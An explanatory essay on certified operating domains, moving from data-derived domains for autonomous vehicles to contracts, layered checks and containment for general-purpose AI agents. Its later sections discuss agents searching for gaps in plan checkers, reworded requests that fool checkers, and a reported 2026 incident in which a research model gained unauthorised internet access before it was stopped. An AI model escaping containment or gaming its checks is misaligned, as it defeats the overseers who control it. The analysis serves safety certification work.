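Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two simplified versions of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The vertical version had 622,110 recorded points and the horizontal one 385,925, and earlier research supplied the true domain of each. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid states, over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one,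 because the recorded points did not cover large parts of either.

In another test, the researchers excluded encounters in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and within eight seconds of their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the recorded points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from the excluded region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and this fell to 0.55% once it had examples of the excluded states.

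A domain that leaves out so many valid states is conservative for $p$ but can make $q$ very large. If a shuttle checked its state once a second, excluding 10% of ordinary states would put it outside $D$ on an average of 360 checks an hour. To guarantee a $q$ of $10^{-4}$ per hour by this method, the operator could allow at most one wrongly excluded check in 36 million. This would take about 36 million held-back records, or 10,000 hours of driving at one record per second.

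The boundary also reflects where data is dense, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, and not where operation is safe. If the recordings contain many hours of driving on a dangerous street, that street is inside the domain, so the operator still has to establish $p$ there by other means.

### An almost-safe domain from traffic recordings

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased...*, use crashes as well as coverage. They look for a region that contains no crash and that the vehicle leaves in any one step with probability below $\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ plays the role of $q$. Their simplest domain has three dimensions: the speeds of a vehicle and the one ahead, and the gap between them. The largest has 17 and describes up to six nearby vehicles and two pedestrians.

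The algorithm starts with all the recorded states and removes every state that the recordings connect, directly or indirectly, to a run with a crash. It wraps the remaining points in an *alpha shape*, a boundary that can follow dents which a convex hull would cover. Finally, it replays the recorded steps in random order and counts how many in a row stay inside. After $N$ such steps,

$$\epsilon \le 1 - e^{\ln(\beta)/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}$$

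with confidence $1 - \beta$. This is the zero-event rule again. At the 99.9% confidence that Weng and colleagues use, the bound is about $6.9/N$ instead of $3/N$.

For human-driven cars following another vehicle on German motorways, 3,276 km of recordings gave an $\epsilon$ of $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per step. The formula implies that the recordings contained more than 100,000 steps, so each step lasted about a second at motorway speed and the bound allows roughly one exit every five hours. For Waymo's cars in the 17-dimensional domain, 41 km of recordings gave an $\epsilon$ of $8.9 \times 10^{-4}$ per step, and the region covered about 1% of the possible states.

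Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the algorithm draws the boundary around the same states that it then replays. Suppose someone records 1,000 independent values of one variable and takes the range from lowest to highest as the domain. Replaying those values can never produce an exit. According to the formula, the chance that its bound is wrong is 0.1%, but the true chance is about 0.8%. More dimensions make the problem much worse. If 8,000 points follow a bell curve in each of 17 independent dimensions, more than half of all new points fall outside their convex hull. An alpha shape is never larger than the hull, so it excludes at least as many. Real traffic is less scattered, but the operator should still draw the boundary from one set of recordings and count exits in another.

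The theorem also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that the recorded steps are a representative sample. Weng and colleagues warn that real recordings may not be representative, so their results for human drivers and Waymo may not reflect how safe either is.

### Shrinking the domain when something breaks

A fault in the vehicle can invalidate $p$ in part of $D$ even if the streets and weather stay the same. In 2018, Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed that a vehicle should restrict its ODD while driving to match what it can still do. Colwell's thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes the design and an implementation.

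*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) summarises the architecture. Health monitors report faults to a manager, which works out the restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them, and a supervisor chooses the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell and colleagues left it to future work to feed these results into the ordinary driving software so that the vehicle could plan around its reduced abilities.

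Suppose a fault cuts the shuttle's obstacle detection range from 40 metres to 20. Its maximum speed then has to fall to about 26 km/h, the same limit as for roadworks first seen from 20 metres. If the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h when the fault occurs, it is outside its new domain for the second and a half or so that it takes to react and slow down. Faults of this kind therefore count towards $q$, however well the shuttle drives afterwards.

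For such short violations, Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of Transitioning Through Operational Design Domains* derives limits on braking capacity and on the time needed to reach safety. These limits determine whether the vehicle may continue or must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Continuing makes sense if the risk of slowing down plus the risk of the remaining trip is lower than the risk of stopping.

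Later work extends the idea to other faults. Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, consider a vehicle whose brakes weaken during a trip. The vehicle looks for a lower maximum speed or a longer following distance at which it can still operate safely, and may have to stop if it can't find one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* instead considers vehicles that a remote operator sometimes drives. It limits the full domain in advance to places where a dedicated on-board system could stop the vehicle acceptably if the connection failed. This makes the domain smaller from the start, but the vehicle still has a fallback if it loses the connection.

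The vehicle also needs an estimate of what it can still do. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) predict whether a vehicle with degraded or failed actuators can still stay close enough to its planned path. They aim for statistical guarantees that hold within each operating regime as well as on average. The separate guarantees matter because faults are rare. If 95% of the data comes from healthy vehicles, a predictor can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about every faulty vehicle.

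### The empty guarantee

An operator who can redraw the domain could define it as wherever the shuttle doesn't crash. The inside bound would then be zero without any testing, because every crash would count as outside the domain. Exits and crashes would be the same events, so $r$ would be 1 and $q$ would be the total rate of harm, which is what the operator was trying to find.

Real specifications can come close to this. According to *When and How Severely* (2026), some count a scenario as inside the ODD if an overall performance measure stays below a threshold, or if a run-time monitor classifies it as inside. The second definition has a similar defect, because a monitor that defines the boundary can never miss an exit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* raises the question of whether a vehicle that needs remote help to get through a construction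 site was inside its ODD at all.

The guarantee means something only if someone can decide whether the system is inside $D$ from conditions observed independently of its performance. An investigator with a map, a speed record and weather station data should be able to tell whether the shuttle was inside $D$ without knowing whether it crashed. The operator may still use test results to choose the boundary. If the shuttle often fails when more than 10 mm of snow is on the road, 10 mm is a sensible limit. But a crash in 8 mm of snow then counts against $p$, and the operator can't declare afterwards that the snow was too difficult.

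In slides on the adaptive ODD, Mut distinguishes a system's capability, which its developer determines, from its ODD, which a third party controls. In his example, the system is capable of braking forces up to 3 kN, but the ODD allows only 2 kN. Defining the two separately helps because evidence can then show that the developer was wrong about what the system can do inside the ODD.

A domain that shrinks after a fault can also meet the requirement, provided the evidence of the fault is independent of the crash. For example, a test target at the depot can show that a sensor's range has fallen to 20 metres. But if the operator infers the shorter range only because the shuttle hit someone 25 metres ahead, the guarantee is empty again.

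### Do data-derived domains pass?

The domains that Christensen and colleagues derive pass this test for new states. Their score depends only on the operating conditions and the stored points, and the same data always gives the same boundary, so two investigators will agree on whether a state is inside. The guarantee could be proved false, because an unsafe state can be inside the boundary. But nobody can check a boundary made from 622,110 points just by observing the surroundings.

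The data-derived region may also be hard to translate into ordinary terms such as rain and road type, and it can differ from the written ODD, as it did for the traffic-sign detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. An operator could certify only the overlap between the written ODD and the data-derived region, but the system would then leave the certified domain more often.

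Weng and colleagues' domains pass this test only in part. Once the boundary is fixed, positions and speeds are enough to decide whether a new state is inside it. But no crash in the recordings used to set the boundary can be inside it, because the algorithm has removed every state connected to a crash.

Weng and colleagues' comparison of two simple car-following programs shows the effect. In simulated traffic, the first drove 5,726 km without a collision and the second had at least one. Yet the second received a larger domain and a lower exit bound ($5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per step, against $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for the first), and the researchers judged it mostly safer. Its collisions would have counted against it if the researchers had fixed the boundary first and then tested both programs on new traffic.

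The same rule applies each time an operator narrows $D$ after an accident. The accident belongs to the old domain's record, and the new domain needs its own evidence for $p$ and a new estimate of $q$, which will usually be higher.

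## Can general-purpose AI agents be given a certified operating domain?

A shuttle does one job, and most of the conditions that matter to it are streets, snow and speed. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out through software tools or a robot's body. It might answer a customer's email one hour and edit a company database the next. Its certified domain, $D$, has to cover who gave the instruction, what the agent may act on, and any physical surroundings.

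The fullest proposal for such a domain is *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper by Saddek Bensalem and colleagues. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on each resident, bring water if needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan, which then goes through three layers of checks.

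### Three checks on one plan

The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that omits the water step, sends the robot into a room during rest hours without permission, or takes it through a bathroom with its cameras on.

The *operational layer* compares the robot's surroundings with the operational design domain (ODD). A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so this layer blocks the visit there. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD, as long as the robot stays below a speed limit.

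The *functional layer* controls the robot's movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force while the robot hands over the water. Someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, so this layer sends an updated map back to the operational layer.

The ODD in this scheme has five kinds of conditions. Three are familiar from vehicles: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. Bensalem and colleagues add governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social conditions such as privacy. These two are harder to monitor than physical conditions such as snow. For example, camera footage can't show whether the caregiver had the authority to give the instruction, so the robot has to rely on records such as a list of permissions. If the list is out of date, the robot can leave its ODD while every sensor reading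 looks normal.

The operational layer also sets an *autonomy envelope*, which specifies how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The run limit caps the horizon, $T$. At the same risk per step, the bound for a run of 50 steps is a hundredth of the bound for 5,000. But a checkpoint justifies a fresh run only if whoever carries it out can tell that the agent is still inside $D$.

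Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. A system can check permission before it acts, its surroundings only once it has sensor readings, and its movement only while it is moving. One program could do all three checks, but they argue that it would then contain three hidden stages that nobody could audit separately. This argument shows why a filter on the plan's text is not enough, but not that three layers are sufficient. It also fits robots best, since the line between surroundings and movement is much less clear for an agent that only edits files.

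### Four formulas for one probability

Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers each meet their guarantee, and let $F_U$, $F_O$ and $F_F$ be the corresponding failures. The system counts as safe only if all three layers succeed. Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{B1:}\quad \Pr(\text{safe}) &\ge b, \quad\text{where } b = p_U + p_O + p_F - 2\\
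\text{B2:}\quad \Pr(\text{safe}) &\ge b + \Pr(F_U \cap F_O) + \Pr(F_U \cap F_F) + \Pr(F_O \cap F_F)\\
\text{B3:}\quad \Pr(\text{safe}) &= 1 - \Pr(F_U \cup F_O \cup F_F)\\
\text{B4:}\quad \Pr(\text{safe}) &= p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others have. For the care robot, they set $p_U = 0.95$, $p_O = 0.90$ and $p_F = 0.92$:

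| Formula | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | 0.770 |
| B2 | Each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs | 0.830 |
| B3 | The same, and all three fail together in 0.4% of runs | 0.826 |
| B4 | $p_{O\vert U} = 0.94$ and $p_{F\vert OU} = 0.96$ | 0.857 |

B1 is correct and needs the least information. B2 is an upper bound on safety, not a lower bound, since its result is higher than the exact figure from B3. Adding the three failure rates counts a run three times if every layer fails, and subtracting the three pairs removes it three times, so the total leaves out the worst runs. An operator who used B2 as a guarantee would overstate how safe the robot is.

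B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree. They differ here because the assumptions contradict each other. If the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of runs, both succeed in 87%, which makes $p_{O|U}$ about 0.916 instead of 0.94. Similarly, $p_{F|OU}$ is about 0.949. With these values B4 also gives 0.826. The numbers are illustrative, but the three-point gap shows what can happen when someone estimates each conditional probability separately without checking that they are consistent.

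B4 resembles the split at first exit. The operational guarantee includes staying inside the ODD, so $1 - p_{O|U}$ is roughly the probability of an exit during a run, and $1 - p_{F|OU}$ is roughly the probability of harm inside it. Under B4, any run with an exit counts as unsafe, which amounts to setting $r$, the probability of harm after an exit, to 1.

Even at 0.857, one run in seven breaks a guarantee. Strong layers also can't make up for a weak one. If failing sensors reduced $p_O$ to 0.75, B1 would fall to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 would increase it only to 0.73.

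Someone trying to deceive the robot could lower $p_O$ much further. In one finding cited by Bensalem and colleagues, leading language models without a dedicated checker miss 12% of out-of-domain requests, and 71% when someone rewords the requests to mislead them. Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built checker would do better. If it did no better than the models on reworded requests, $p_O$ would be 0.29, and B1 would guarantee safety in only 16% of runs.

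### Failures shared by several layers

If the same language model runs several layers, one fault can make them all fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues argue that this correlation makes the bounds more cautious than necessary, though still valid.

This is right for an estimate that assumes independence, if any single failure makes the system unsafe, as when the shuttle needed both cameras. Multiplying 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 gives 0.787, while the overlapping failures in the example give 0.826.

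But the layers may also act as backups for one another. If the user layer wrongly approves a visit to a restricted room, the operational layer can still block it, so the robot enters only if both fail. Correlated failures then make the independence estimate too optimistic, as they did when one working camera was enough. If harm requires all three layers to fail, the estimate under independence is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.04% of runs, but the assumed rate in the example is 0.4%, ten times as high. A designer who adds layers as backups therefore can't assume that correlation only makes the independence estimate overcautious.

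The functional layer can avoid some shared failures by using a controller based on a physical model that has nothing in common with the language model. Using different language models for the other layers helps less because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, leading models learn from much of the same data, and every layer still has to work from the same plan.

### Estimating the probabilities

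An operator also needs evidence for each probability, and agent logs are hard to use as evidence because each step depends on the steps before it. Suppose a log contains 1,000 steps from ten sessions, with no violations. If the steps were independent, the zero-event rule would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate per step. But if each session goes well or badly as a whole, the log contains only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26% of sessions going badly.

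Statisticians have methods for dependent data, but Bensalem and colleagues report that nobody has extended them to runs of varying length across several layers. Errors also add up, so if the operator knows each of the three probabilities to within two percentage points, B1 can be off by six points.

The probabilities can also change after the test. The surroundings may drift from the validated ones, or the language model may start to produce new kinds of plans. Replacing the model means estimating everything again. If several agents work together, one can mislead another without any single message looking malicious, so Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. They describe the formulas as a target for certification and don't claim that anyone can use them to issue certificates yet.

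### Contracts for software agents

Other proposals from 2026 use contracts for agents that work mainly with software. Varun Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts specify preconditions, rules the agent must keep, policies, and ways to recover from a violation. Bensalem and colleagues report that the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

That helps find drift early, but some difference was inevitable because an agent without a contract has no rules to check itself against. The count also leaves out violations that the contract's checks missed, so it can't provide an exit rate or a probability of harm. A sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), studies several such agents working together and seeks a bound on their combined reliability without assuming that they fail independently.

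*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In the paper's example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. While the service works, software can check every refund exactly. But if the service supplies a limit of £5,000 instead of £50, the assumption has failed, and the agent can pay out far too much without breaking its contract. A company using the agent therefore still needs to know how often the service is wrong.

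In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract lists the caller's authority, the state of the session, the evidence the agent must have and the acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the task or passing it to a person. Limits that several contracts share go into a separate *operating envelope* with its own version number. An investigator could then look up which limits applied when something went wrong, and the company could not quietly change them afterwards.

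*Agent Contracts* (2026) instead limits an agent's time and resources, including what it passes on to other agents. A spending limit is much easier to define than an ordinary situation, and software can check it. The limit isn't perfectly firm, because stopping a model mid-task would need support from its provider. An agent can also do a lot of damage within a small budget, so a budget can't replace limits on what the agent does.

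### What makes an agent harder to confine

The shuttle's operator can start from a standard list of weather and road conditions, but no such list could cover everything an agent might encounter. An agent's operator can instead adopt a restrictive definition, under which the agent may use only named tools, folders and websites, and software can block everything else. This sets a clear boundary on what the agent can access, but not on the content it finds there. An agent that reads email will encounter whatever people send it, and nobody can measure whether a message is ordinary the way they can measure snow depth. Narrowing access further makes the boundary easier to enforce, but an agent that can only read one folder and draft replies is no longer general-purpose.

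Agents also change the conditions they work in. Driving a shuttle doesn't change the streets, but a software agent can install programs, alter permissions or start other agents. After an hour, it may be working on a computer that differs greatly from the validated one. The operator can undo changes to the computer by restoring a clean copy after each task, but this doesn't recall emails the agent has sent.

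An agent that searches for the best way to finish a task may also find gaps in its limits. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one forbidden plan in a million. An agent that tries a million different forbidden plans and carries out whichever passes has a 63% chance of getting one through. It may do this without intending harm if some forbidden plans finish the task faster than permitted ones. An exit rate measured on agents that seldom search near the boundary will therefore underestimate the rate for agents that search hard.

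A barrier certificate can in principle handle this if its growth condition holds for every permitted action $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x,\ a] \le V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every permitted } a$$

The probability of leaving $D$ within $T$ steps is then at most $V(x_0) + cT$ whatever strategy the agent follows, just as no strategy improves the gambler's odds. However, the model must now be right for every permitted action, including combinations nobody has tried, and the most dangerous action determines $c$. Such a bound may be feasible for an agent with a few simple tools, but nobody has a model accurate enough to derive one for an agent that can write and run any program.

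### Certifying what an agent makes

Sceptics of formal verification object that a proof applies to a model, and that no model covers everything a general-purpose agent can affect. Proponents of guarantees for agents accept part of this objection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* states that no earlier formal method for software transfers directly to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, because these agents are specified by prompts and behave partly at random. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no proofs where possible, but settle for probabilistic guarantees for a whole agent because they consider such proofs ill-defined when the same instruction can produce different plans.

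Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, but explicit beliefs can still be false. A stronger reply is to certify what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, develops this idea in the thesis she wrote for ARIA in May 2026. AI agents would do the hard work of searching for proofs and certificates, and a small, trusted program would check them.

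A general-purpose AI could, for example, design the shuttle's steering and supply a barrier certificate for it. If the certificate passes the check, the engineer doesn't need to trust the AI that found it. The shuttle has a certified domain of streets, weather and speeds, even though the AI does not have one.

The checker can't verify that the certificate describes the real shuttle. ARIA's thesis acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. It therefore calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and for monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. It also calls for models that can represent uncertainty when nobody can give it a probability. An engineer could then include floods without inventing a flood rate, but would still need to put a limit on that rate to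 get a useful exit bound.

This approach suits software best, because a program's behaviour follows from exact rules, at least while the hardware works. It offers much less for an agent that negotiates with a supplier or advises a patient, and the sceptics' objection still applies there, because the agent's effects depend on how people react.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards systems where proofs work best. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's actions before they take effect. It now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and is concentrating on making society more resilient.

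The programme also cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said it would probably have selected no team for that phase because many of the necessary capabilities were likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to its verification tools. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director.

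The first applications focus on cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use, from code on Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. The programme will end in late 2027. A proof about containment software would help keep an agent within its limits, but it wouldn't show that everything the agent does within them is safe.

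### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI keeps research models in isolated computing environments while it trains them. On 20 September 2026, one of these models gained limited internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

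The isolated environment had a boundary that an outsider could check, because the model either had internet access or didn't. It was still not a certified domain in the strict sense, because it had no proven bound on harm. The model was outside the environment for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. At least 91% of the time between the start of the incident and the stop came after the monitor had detected it, so a faster response would have helped far more here than a faster monitor.

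OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now runs without an internet connection. OpenAI has also added two independent layers of blocks, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails. If detection again took 15 minutes, the model would be outside its certified domain for less than 16 minutes, about one eleventh as long as before. That should lower the risk after an exit, though perhaps not elevenfold, because a fast agent can do a lot in its first few minutes.

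OpenAI has several of its strongest models continually try to break the containment to reduce the number of exits. This testing is better evidence than a count of hours without an exit, because the models search for gaps deliberately. But it doesn't give an upper bound on the exit rate, since another model might find a gap they missed. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published by KSL.

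OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and was broadly reviewing its models' past activity. Any incident found only in that review was an exit from the operating domain that the monitor missed at the time, so an estimate of the monitor's miss rate would have to include it.

Isolation can't continue once a model starts ordinary work. Before public release, OpenAI's staff use new models with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. The company then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring, software that blocks dangerous requests, and *alignment*, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The model and its safeguards must undergo a safety review before this use begins. In the terms used for the shuttle, the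 company is moving the model to a much larger domain, and a low exit rate in the isolated environment is weak evidence of how the model will behave there.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argues that companies should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. A shuttle still faces the same snow after a software update, so its operator can keep the record of how often snow took it outside its certified domain. A more capable AI model may find ways past its limits that the previous model couldn't, so even if the previous model went years without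 an exit, that would be weak evidence about the new one.
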